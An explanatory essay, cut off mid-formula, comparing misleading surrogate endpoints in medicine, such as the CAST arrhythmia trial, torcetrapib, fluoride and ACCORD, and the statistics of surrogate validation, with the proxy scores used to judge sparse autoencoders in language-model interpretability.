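# Surrogate endpoint failures in medicine and the proxy scores used to judge sparse dictionaries

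## Surrogate endpoints and the scores given to sparse dictionaries

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in a clinical trial in place of the outcome of interest. For example, a trial can measure blood pressure instead of strokes, because a drug's effect on blood pressure shows early while strokes take years to accumulate. Doctors have relied on surrogates for decades, and a few turned out to be badly misleading. Researchers who study the internals of language models now train sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into pieces a person may be able to name. They similarly judge the results by scores that stand in for usefulness. Both practices rely on the prediction that whatever improves the surrogate will also improve what it stands for.

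### Endpoints in medicine

The official definitions come from two United States agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines an endpoint as a precisely specified variable that investigators analyse statistically to answer a research question. It defines a clinical outcome as describing how a person "feels, functions or survives". The glossary has no entry for "clinical endpoint", but the term ordinarily means an endpoint that measures a clinical outcome directly. As examples, the cardiologist Mike Lauer lists premature death, heart attack, stroke, disability, pain and unplanned hospital stays in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018).

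A biomarker is a measured sign of a process in the body, healthy or diseased, or of the body's response to a treatment. Examples include cholesterol and the size of a tumour on a scan. As the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary defines it, a biomarker is not a measure of how a person feels, functions or survives. It becomes a surrogate endpoint when investigators use it in a trial in place of such a measure. A surrogate does not measure the clinical benefit itself, but investigators expect it to predict that benefit, based on epidemiology, earlier treatments or the biology of the disease. US regulators group surrogates by the strength of the evidence for them. Candidate surrogates are still under evaluation, "reasonably likely" ones have a good rationale but too little trial data, and validated ones have strong clinical data showing that an effect on the marker predicts a specific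 benefit. The validated examples in the glossary's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) include LDL cholesterol for heart attacks and other cardiovascular events, and the amount of HIV genetic material in the blood for control of that disease.

Trials that use surrogates are easier, faster and cheaper, according to Lauer, mostly because they need fewer patients, sometimes far fewer. Surrogates are also used for ethical reasons. Once good blood pressure drugs exist, investigators cannot decently give half their patients a placebo and wait for strokes. And where a serious illness has no treatment, a surrogate can bring a drug to patients sooner. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency approved 45 percent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate. Its public table now lists more than 200 surrogates, but the Federation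 of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* criticizes the table for not stating how strong the evidence for each one is. That omission matters because a plausible surrogate can fail. In one famous trial, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack raised the death rate.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The second set of terms comes from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation. These lists contain everything the model has computed about the token so far.

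Most of these numbers, or neurons, do not have a single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their favoured explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. If that is right, researchers should look for directions rather than study individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding these directions, and it builds on decades of earlier work on sparse coding. The large set of directions it learns is called the dictionary, though researchers often use that name for the whole autoencoder. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent.

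Take the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, which has 512 neurons, and their main dictionary, which has 4,096 latents. For one token the activation $x$ is a list of 512 numbers. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds an offset, and so produces 4,096 numbers, one per latent. It then sets every negative number to zero, an operation called ReLU. Training arranges matters so that only a few latents stay above zero on any given token, and those are the active ones. The decoder holds a direction for each latent, itself a list of 512 numbers. It multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's value and adds up the results with another offset. What comes out is the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. In the notation of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for dictionaries,

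$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

where $h$ holds the latents' values. If three latents are active with values 4, 2 and 1, the rebuilt activation is four times the first direction, twice the second and once the third, plus the offset $b_D$. Copying 512 numbers through 4,096 would be no feat at all if every latent could take part. The restriction to a few is what forces the network to find directions that each carry a good deal of meaning.

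Sparse dictionaries sometimes plainly succeed in isolating a recognisable feature. One latent in the dictionary trained by Bricken and colleagues responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mix of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues say they chose this example because it was easy to analyse.

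Training adjusts the weights to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second, the sum of the latents' values, is a penalty for using too many of them, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The standard loss uses this sum as a surrogate for the number of active latents, which one would rather penalise directly. Gradient descent works by small adjustments, and when a latent's value slips from 4 to 3.9, the sum changes but the number of active latents does not. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes two side effects of penalising the sum. The penalty pushes down the values of useful latents along with the rest, which harms the reconstruction. Training could also shrink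 the penalty without using fewer latents, by making the values small and the decoder's directions long, unless the directions' length is fixed.

Most later designs try to remove that sum, and the comparisons between dictionaries mention five types. The ReLU dictionary is the original and uses the loss above. A TopK dictionary needs no penalty because it keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens instead, so tokens with more information can use more latents (in the tests of Bussmann and colleagues, the number per token ranged from one to over 80). Every dictionary in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents using an approximate gradient. A Matryoshka dictionary, named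 after the Russian nesting dolls, has a hierarchical design meant to capture both broad and narrow concepts.

### The scores

The obvious way to judge a dictionary would be to compare its latents with the features that the language model really uses. Karvonen and colleagues point out that nobody has a list of those features, so researchers rely on quantities they can compute without one. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would measure a dictionary's quality. They tried a measure of total information, but it did not generally correlate with how interpretable the latents seemed to them. Instead, they read latents by eye, checked how often they were active, measured the reconstruction, and experimented on toy models whose true features they knew. Four proxy scores have since become common.

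**L0** is the average number of latents active per token. A lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the usual range, for dictionaries that may have tens of thousands of latents or more.

**Explained variance** is the reconstruction error put on a common scale. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, divide the squared error by the error one would make by always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$. Explained variance is one minus that ratio:

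$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Explained variance is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and 0 when it is no better than predicting the mean. More active latents (a higher L0) allow a more accurate reconstruction, so there is a trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. A new design usually counts as an improvement if it has a smaller reconstruction error at the same L0.

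**Loss recovered** asks whether the language model still works with the copy in place of the original. One runs the model, swaps in the rebuilt activation, and measures the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model predicts the next token badly. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the untouched model's loss, $H^*$ the loss with the rebuilt activation, and $H_0$ the loss when one replaces the activation with zeros. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 3, 3.5 and 13. The score is then 9.5 out of 10, or 95 percent.

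A high score can be misleading because deleting an activation damages a model so badly that even a poor copy of the activation undoes most of the damage. The largest dictionary of Gao and colleagues, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2 percent on GPT-4. Comparing pretraining compute is much more informative. With that dictionary in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

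**The automated interpretability score** measures how well a short description of a latent predicts its activity. The method comes from work on single neurons, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to very large dictionaries. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record where a latent is active. A language model then reads a sample of those passages, with the activating words marked, and writes a short description. In one of the paper's examples, the description of a latent active on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" refers to words for directional movement, often a return or reversal. To test the description, a language model acting as judge receives it with a new set of passages and has to identify the ones that activate the latent, a test the paper calls detection. In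 a variant called fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. In simulation, an older and more computationally demanding method, the judge predicts the latent's strength on each word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

Karvonen and colleagues use a version close to detection, on a sample of 1,000 latents from each dictionary. The test for each latent contains 14 passages, ten drawn at random and four that activate it, and the score reflects how accurately the judge sorts them. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would be right in ten cases out of 14, or 71 percent, so an average of 80 percent would be only nine points better than that.

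The four scores are used at different stages. Squared error is part of the training loss for all the types of dictionary above, and sparsity is imposed during training through either a penalty or a fixed budget. Training optimises both directly, so wherever they diverge from usefulness, it will tend to widen the gap. Loss recovered is normally measured after training, but it is hardly independent of squared error. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed L0, the damage to the model's predictions fell smoothly with squared error as dictionaries grew. The interpretability score is usually used only to compare finished dictionaries. No optimiser works on it directly, but it can still influence which designs researchers keep.

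### What the scores stand for

Gao and colleagues say outright that a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction is not the end goal, which is to find features useful for applications. Three applications have produced most of the evidence:

- Probing means training a simple classifier to read a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a model's activations, and in sparse probing the classifier may use only a few latents.
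- Steering means changing what a model writes by adding or altering a direction in its activations, as Bricken and colleagues did when they held the Arabic latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers.
- Unlearning means suppressing one body of knowledge, for instance dangerous biology, while leaving the model's other abilities intact.

In medical terms, a change to a dictionary's training is the treatment, the proxy score is the surrogate endpoint, and success at probing, steering or unlearning is the clinical endpoint. Critics of dictionaries claim that dictionaries perform worse than simpler methods on these tasks, and that the proxy scores don't show which dictionaries are more useful. Neither claim implies the other. The scores could rank dictionaries correctly even if simpler methods outperformed all of them, and could rank them no better than chance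 even if all of them outperformed simpler methods. The comparison with surrogate endpoints bears on the second claim, because it concerns whether a training change that improves a proxy score also makes the dictionary more useful.

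## Clinical trials in which the surrogate misled

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) found that the heart drugs encainide and flecainide raised the death rate. Its investigators analysed the same patients for years afterwards, so their papers show both how many people died and where the reasoning behind the drugs went wrong.

### Extra heartbeats and sudden death

Many people who survive a heart attack later have ventricular premature beats, which are extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers and interrupt its regular rhythm. These beats often cause no symptoms, but patients who have them are more likely to die suddenly from a far more serious rhythm disturbance that stops the heart from pumping.

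Extra heartbeats after a heart attack were strongly associated with death. Ruberman and colleagues (1981) recorded the heartbeats of 1,739 male survivors for one hour and followed the men for five years. Among men with complex extra beats, meaning beats that came in runs or landed on the tail end of the previous beat, 25 percent died suddenly of coronary causes, compared with 6 percent of men without extra beats. Complex extra beats remained the strongest influence on sudden death after adjustment for other clinical factors. The association also held among patients at otherwise low risk. In *Prognostic significance of ventricular ectopic activity in survivors of acute myocardial infarction*, mortality in the lowest-risk group was 9.1 percent with extra beats and 2.4 percent without them.

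Drugs that suppressed the extra beats already existed. Lauer recalls in his NIH article that doctors reasoned that because extra beats meant a higher risk of sudden death, removing them should lower the risk. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*, a registry entry for the trial that preceded CAST, calls the potential reduction in mortality "tremendous". CAPS began in 1982 and compared four drugs with a placebo in about 500 patients. Its purpose was to find drugs that suppressed extra beats safely, and it could not show whether suppressing them saved lives. In a smaller trial, the drug aprindine had reduced arrhythmias without a significant effect on deaths within a year (12 on the drug and 16 on placebo).

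Doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide widely before better evidence was available. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one of the drugs in April 1989, according to Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989). The FDA had approved both drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias, and for milder ones that caused symptoms if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. Doctors also commonly used them to suppress benign extra beats. Maloney, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, complained that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' ability to cause arrhythmias.

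Many doctors objected that a placebo trial would be unethical, because they thought the drugs obviously worked. The manufacturers' records seemed to support them. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that these records covered more than 3,000 patients and showed no sign of serious danger. But some heart attack survivors die whatever their treatment, so without a placebo group it is very hard to tell whether a drug has added to the deaths.

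### The trial and its results

According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the trial began enrolling patients in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, with a target of 4,400. Eligible patients had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, mild symptoms or none, and a heart that pumped less strongly than normal.

In a run-in phase before the comparison with placebo, doctors openly gave each patient one of the study drugs and looked for a drug and dose that suppressed the extra beats. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, an official summary, patients qualified for the main trial only if the drug cut their extra beats by at least 80 percent and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90 percent. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. Neither the patients nor their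 doctors knew which.

This design makes CAST an unusually direct test of the surrogate. The drugs had already greatly reduced patients' extra beats before the comparison began, so if the drugs failed to save lives, inadequate suppression could not explain it.

The trial's independent safety board reviewed the data in April 1989, and the encainide and flecainide parts ended that month. The *Preliminary report* (1989) followed in August. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on the two drugs had died (7.7 percent), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The relative risk was 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) summarises the final analysis, in which 63 patients on the drugs and 26 on placebo had died.

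| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, account for most of the difference. The drugs also seem to have made new heart attacks harder to survive, since 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after one, compared with three on placebo. Nonfatal problems, including fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks, were about as common in both groups, so a doctor watching for them would have seen nothing unusual. The investigators could not say how the drugs killed patients.

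Published patient counts for CAST differ, mostly because they refer to different stages of the trial. By 30 March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients, and Lauer's figure of over 2,000 randomized patients probably refers to this group. The drugs adequately suppressed extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients entered the main comparison. Of these, 272 received a third drug, moricizine, or its placebo, leaving the 1,455 patients in the preliminary report. The final analysis includes 1,498 patients, 43 more than the preliminary report, and 11 more deaths. The most likely explanation is that it added patients and deaths from the weeks between the March cut-off and the end of treatment with the other two drugs, though the published summaries do not confirm this.

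### What the run-in concealed

The run-in kept many of the most vulnerable patients out of the main trial. Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991), in *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, studied 318 patients who survived the run-in but never entered the randomized comparison. In about 70 percent of them, the drugs had failed to suppress the extra beats, had caused adverse events, or both. Later, 8.5 percent of the excluded patients died or needed resuscitation from cardiac arrest, compared with 4 percent of the patients on placebo. The excluded patients were older and had weaker hearts, and when Wyse and colleagues matched them with similar placebo patients, the gap was no longer significant. Selection therefore partly explains the placebo group's low death rate. This doesn't undermine the comparison between drug and placebo, since both groups had passed the same selection,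 but it means that CAST measured the drugs' effect in patients who had already shown they could tolerate them.

The run-in had no placebo group, so the investigators could not tell how many patients the drugs killed in the first days of treatment. They corrected this in CAST-II, which continued with moricizine alone. To find patients with more to gain, they also limited enrolment to 4 to 90 days after a heart attack, under a new protocol set out in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). The first phase lasted 14 days and compared moricizine with placebo or no treatment. Of 665 patients on moricizine, 17 died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 others.

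CAST-II then stopped early. By then the investigators put the chance of finding a survival benefit by completing the trial at less than 8 percent. In the long-term phase, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) repeats the investigators' verdict that the treatment was "not only ineffective but also harmful". The evidence of harm comes almost entirely from only 20 events in the first two weeks.

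### Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress

The investigators later pooled the two trials and compared patients by how easily a drug had suppressed their extra beats. Suppression had been easy in 1,778 patients and hard in 1,173. The easy group's risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest was 0.59 times that of the hard group, and still 0.66 times after the investigators adjusted for other differences. Oddly, the easy group had started with more extra beats. They also had stronger hearts on average and less history of heart failure.

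Patients who responded well to the drug were therefore likely to live longer anyway. Before CAST, a doctor who compared patients whose extra beats had disappeared on the drug with patients whose extra beats had persisted would have found that the first group lived longer. The doctor would naturally have credited the drug, even though it was more than doubling the death rate. Only the comparison with placebo separates the drug's effect from the better prognosis of patients who respond to it.

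The result also changes the interpretation of the original correlation between extra beats and sudden death. The beats may cause sudden death, or damaged heart muscle may cause both. If damaged muscle causes both, a drug can remove the beats without reducing the risk of death. The pooled analysis supports this second explanation but does not prove it, because investigators cannot randomly assign patients to have extra beats that are easy to suppress, and adjustment only accounts for differences they measured.

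*Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia* (Denes, Gillis and colleagues, 1991) found that CAST patients with more frequent extra beats died more often if they were on encainide or flecainide, but found no such relation in the placebo group. This is only weak evidence against a correlation between extra beats and death in untreated patients, because the placebo group had only 26 events and all of its members had frequent extra beats to begin with, which left less variation in which to detect a correlation.

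Doctors were right that sudden death was common enough to be worth preventing. Lauer notes that trials have since shown that implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart when a deadly rhythm starts, save lives. They stop the deadly rhythm itself and don't depend on suppressing the extra beats.

### HDL cholesterol, bone density and blood sugar

Similar failures have occurred with treatments unrelated to heart rhythm. People with more HDL, or "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, and the drug torcetrapib raised HDL more than any earlier treatment in wide use. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues tested it in the ILLUMINATE trial, reported in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (2007). All 15,067 patients took a statin, a standard drug for lowering LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by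 72 percent and LDL had fallen by 25 percent in the torcetrapib group.

Torcetrapib looked very promising judged by its effects on HDL and LDL cholesterol, but 93 patients who took it with a statin died, compared with 59 who took the statin alone. Major cardiovascular events were also 25 percent more frequent with torcetrapib, and the trial ended early, in December 2006. The drug raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mmHg, which may explain part of the harm.

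Low bone density predicts fractures, and fluoride increases bone density. In *Effect of Fluoride Treatment on the Fracture Rate in Postmenopausal Women with Osteoporosis* (1990), Riggs, Hodgson and colleagues gave 202 women with osteoporosis and previous spinal fractures either fluoride or a placebo for four years. Both groups also received calcium. Fluoride raised bone density by 35 percent in the lower spine and about 12 percent in the upper thigh bone, but density in the shaft of a forearm bone fell by 4 percent.

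Fluoride raised the mineral density of the women's spines by 35 percent but gave no visible protection against spinal fractures. The women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures and those on placebo had 136, a difference that could be due to chance. Outside the spine, the fluoride group had 72 fractures and the placebo group had 24. A bone scan measures how much mineral a bone contains, and the mineral that fluoride adds seems to make poor-quality bone.

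The third marker, glycated haemoglobin, is the share of the blood's haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it. It reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, and diabetics with higher levels have more heart disease. The ACCORD trial, reported in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008), enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Doctors aimed for a level below 6 percent in one half of the patients and between 7 and 7.9 percent in the other. The median level started at 8.1 percent and fell within a year to 6.4 percent in the first group and 7.5 percent in the second.

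After an average of three and a half years, 257 patients under intensive treatment had died, against 203 under standard treatment, and the investigators ended the intensive treatment early. This case is less clear than the other two. The confidence interval for the 22 percent increase in mortality ran from 1 to 46 percent, barely excluding zero, and intensively treated patients had fewer nonfatal heart attacks. The ADVANCE trial, which lowered blood sugar more gradually in a similar number of diabetics, found no increase in deaths. ACCORD tested a strategy that used many drugs in many combinations, so the fault may lie in how doctors pursued the target. Even so, the surrogate misled in the way that matters to patients, because the treatment that improved their blood sugar readings did not prolong their lives.

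### Surrogates that held up

A list of famous failures gives a skewed impression, because surrogates that work get less attention. Blood pressure has perhaps the best record. *Blood pressure lowering for prevention of cardiovascular disease and death* (Ettehad, Emdin and colleagues, 2016) combined 123 trials with over 600,000 participants. For every 10 mmHg by which treatment lowered systolic pressure, patients had about 27 percent fewer strokes and 13 percent fewer deaths. The trials covered several classes of drug that lower blood pressure in different ways, so the benefit is less likely to come from some other effect of one particular drug.

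The evidence for LDL cholesterol under statins is nearly as good. *Efficacy and safety of more intensive lowering of LDL cholesterol* (Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, 2010) pooled 26 trials with about 170,000 participants. Each reduction of 1 mmol per litre cut heart attacks, strokes and similar events by roughly a fifth, and deaths by a tenth. This evidence does not extend to every drug that lowers LDL. Torcetrapib lowered it by an amount that would normally bring a clear benefit, but the patients did worse. The failure was milder in the HERS trial of 1998, which tested hormone therapy in 2,763 women with heart disease. The hormones lowered LDL by 11 percent and raised HDL by 10 percent relative to placebo, but 172 women on hormones had a heart attack or died of heart disease, against 176 on placebo.

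In HIV, the surrogate is the amount of virus in the blood, or viral load. Hammer, Squires and colleagues (1997) compared a three-drug combination with a two-drug one in 1,156 patients with advanced infection. The third drug, indinavir, was a protease inhibitor, a new class at the time. Viral load fell much further on three drugs, and 6 percent of those patients developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 percent on two drugs. Unlike extra heartbeats or HDL cholesterol, viral load directly measures the cause of the disease.

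### How often surrogates predict survival in cancer trials

Individual cases cannot show how often surrogates work, but cancer trials give a better idea, because they routinely use surrogates and many eventually report deaths as well. Two common surrogates are the share of patients whose tumours shrink and progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. Both stand in for overall survival, which is how long patients live.

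To check such a surrogate, researchers collect many trials and ask whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved survival most. Statisticians call this relationship a trial-level association. The evidence before CAST instead came from individual patients, and showed only that those with more extra beats died sooner.

In *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology*, Prasad, Kim and colleagues (2015) collected 65 published correlations between surrogates and survival from 36 papers. They rated 34 (52 percent) as low, meaning below 0.7, 16 as medium, and only 15 (23 percent) as high, meaning 0.85 or above. At a correlation of 0.7, differences in the surrogate account for only about half of the variation in survival benefit from trial to trial. Haslam, Hey and colleagues extended the search in 2019 and found that strong correlations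 were still in the minority.

A low correlation usually means that a gain on the surrogate is a poor predictor of survival. Treatments that improve the surrogate but harm patients, as in CAST, are much rarer, and these figures do not measure how often they occur. Some low correlations may also understate how well the surrogate predicts survival, because patients whose tumours grow often switch to another drug, sometimes the one being tested, which blurs any difference in survival. On the other hand, the checks generally used only some of the relevant trials, and researchers are more likely to check a surrogate they already have reason to trust.

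The results also vary with the kind of cancer and the stage of treatment. After surgery for colon cancer, the time until the disease returns tracks survival closely. Sargent, Wieand and colleagues showed this in 2005 with data on 20,898 patients from 18 trials, most of which tested variants of the same chemotherapy. Their result does not necessarily hold for a drug that works differently, or for patients whose cancer has already spread.

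## What statistics requires of a surrogate

The case for suppressing extra heartbeats rested on a correlation across patients. The biostatisticians Fleming and DeMets wrote in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Grey hair, for example, correlates with death, but nobody expects dyeing it to prolong life. A surrogate must meet a much stronger condition: a treatment's effect on the marker must predict its effect on the outcome.

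Quinidine, another heart drug, shows the difference in patients. It helps people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, keep a normal rhythm after doctors restore it. Across six trials that Fleming and DeMets cite, 50 percent of patients on quinidine still had a normal rhythm after a year, compared with 25 percent of those not taking it. But mortality was 2.9 percent with the drug and 0.8 percent without it.

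### Four routes to failure

Fleming and DeMets drew four causal diagrams of how a surrogate can fail. In one, the disease produces both the marker and the outcome, but the marker is not on the causal path to the outcome, so a treatment can remove the marker without changing the outcome. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack may have been such a marker. The same worry arose over a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer, which used cancer found on biopsy as its surrogate. About 30 percent of men over 50 have a prostate cancer that causes no symptoms, and fewer than 3 percent develop a fatal one. If finasteride prevents only the harmless tumours, it will reduce the number of cancers found on biopsy without reducing deaths.

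In another diagram, the disease harms patients along several paths, and the treatment blocks only the path through the marker. Patients benefit, but less than expected from the change in the marker. If half of all deaths from a disease occur through the marker, a drug that eliminates the marker can prevent at most half of the deaths.

The reverse can also happen, when a treatment works along a path that bypasses the marker. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) gives the example of blood pressure, which may be a fair surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of two drugs for high blood pressure but is unlikely to suit a comparison of cholesterol drugs. A trial that measured only blood pressure could dismiss a cholesterol drug that prevents heart attacks. Patients would then miss out on a good treatment, and the mistake would attract less notice than a harmful drug does,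 because researchers rarely follow up a treatment that seemed to do nothing.

In the remaining route, which Fleming and DeMets consider the most important, the treatment has effects unrelated to the disease. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, including diets, hormones and several kinds of drug. On average, the treatments lowered cholesterol by 10 percent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent and overall mortality rose by 1 percent. A later trial of simvastatin, a statin, found 30 percent fewer deaths, so the extra deaths probably came from some of the older treatments and not from low cholesterol itself.

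These diagrams are hard to apply to actual cases. Fleming and DeMets describe their own attempt to match them to past failures as speculation, because even in retrospect researchers do not understand the diseases or the drugs well enough.

A surrogate is most likely to be valid when the disease has only one causal path, the marker lies on it, and the treatment affects the outcome only through the marker. Even then, a noisy measurement can hide a real benefit, and a statistically significant change in the marker can be too small or too brief to help anyone. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets worried that the change was too brief with protease inhibitors, which substantially reduced the amount of HIV in the blood but only for a short time. The 1997 indinavir trial suggests that the reduction lasted long enough to help patients.

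### Prentice's criterion

Prentice turned the intuition into a definition. Write $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the true outcome, and let $f$ stand for a probability distribution. Then $S$ is a surrogate for $T$ if

$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T)$$

In words, the treatment changes the marker if and only if it changes the outcome. A statistical test for an effect on the marker is therefore also a test for an effect on the outcome, though the definition doesn't cover the size of the effect. The definition also applies only to particular treatments. Prentice thought it impractical to look for a marker that could replace an outcome for every treatment.

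Checking the definition directly would take a large number of trials, so Prentice proposed a condition that investigators can examine within one:

$$f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$$

Once a patient's marker is known, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction of the outcome. In CAST, this condition requires that two patients with equally few extra beats run the same risk of death, even if only one of them takes flecainide. A drug that is dangerous in ways the marker doesn't reflect violates the condition. The marker must also help predict the outcome, which is usually easy to show.

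The condition on treatment is far harder to establish. It asserts that a difference is zero, and a trial that finds no significant difference may simply have had too few patients. One proposed remedy was to estimate how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. If $\beta$ is the effect on the outcome and $\beta_S$ is the effect that remains after adjustment for the surrogate, the "proportion explained" is

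$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

For a good surrogate, the proportion explained should be close to 100 percent. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, computed it for two trials of chemotherapy in advanced ovarian cancer, with the time until the cancer progressed as the surrogate and survival as the outcome. The estimate was 134 percent, although a proportion cannot exceed 100 percent. In a trial of interferon for an eye disease, where eyesight at six months was the surrogate for eyesight at a year, the estimate was 61 percent, with a confidence interval from −19 to 141 percent.

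The interval is so wide because the formula divides by the treatment's effect on the outcome, which most trials measure poorly. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) concludes that the method works only when that effect is "massively significant", which is rare. The requirement is also somewhat circular, because investigators want a surrogate when they do not yet know whether the treatment improves the outcome, but they can validate the surrogate only with a trial that has already answered that question.

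A treatment can change a marker markedly without changing the outcome, even when the marker satisfies the condition perfectly. Buyse and Molenberghs invented a dataset in which the marker has three levels and, within each level, the outcome is the same with and without treatment. The treatment moves patients out of the middle level towards both the best and the worst. The effects of these two shifts on the outcome cancel exactly, so in each group 220 of 500 patients have one outcome and 280 have the other.

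### Association across patients and across trials

Buyse and Molenberghs replaced the proportion explained with two quantities. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. The adjusted association is the association between surrogate and outcome in individual patients, after adjustment for treatment. In the two ovarian cancer trials, the relative effect was 0.65. The adjusted correlation was 0.944, so patients whose cancer progressed late almost always died late.

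The relative effect can be used to predict a new drug's effect on the true endpoint by multiplying its effect on the surrogate by 0.65. This assumes that the effects on the two endpoints are related by a straight line through zero and that the new drug will lie on it. A single comparison can't test either assumption because it supplies only one point, and many lines pass through one point. Only further trials can show whether the assumptions hold.

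Buyse and colleagues therefore extended the method to many trials. Their model has two stages. In the first, each trial $i$ yields two treatment effects, $\alpha_i$ on the surrogate and $\beta_i$ on the outcome. For patient $j$ in that trial,

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

where the $\mu$ terms are the averages without the new treatment and the $\varepsilon$ terms are what is left over for each patient. The second stage puts each trial on a graph as one point, with $\alpha_i$ on the horizontal axis and $\beta_i$ on the vertical one, and asks how closely the points follow a line.

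Each stage has its own R-squared, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of variation one quantity accounts for in another:

$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \frac{\sigma_{ST}^2}{\sigma_{SS}\,\sigma_{TT}}, \qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{d_{ab}^2}{d_{aa}\,d_{bb}}$$

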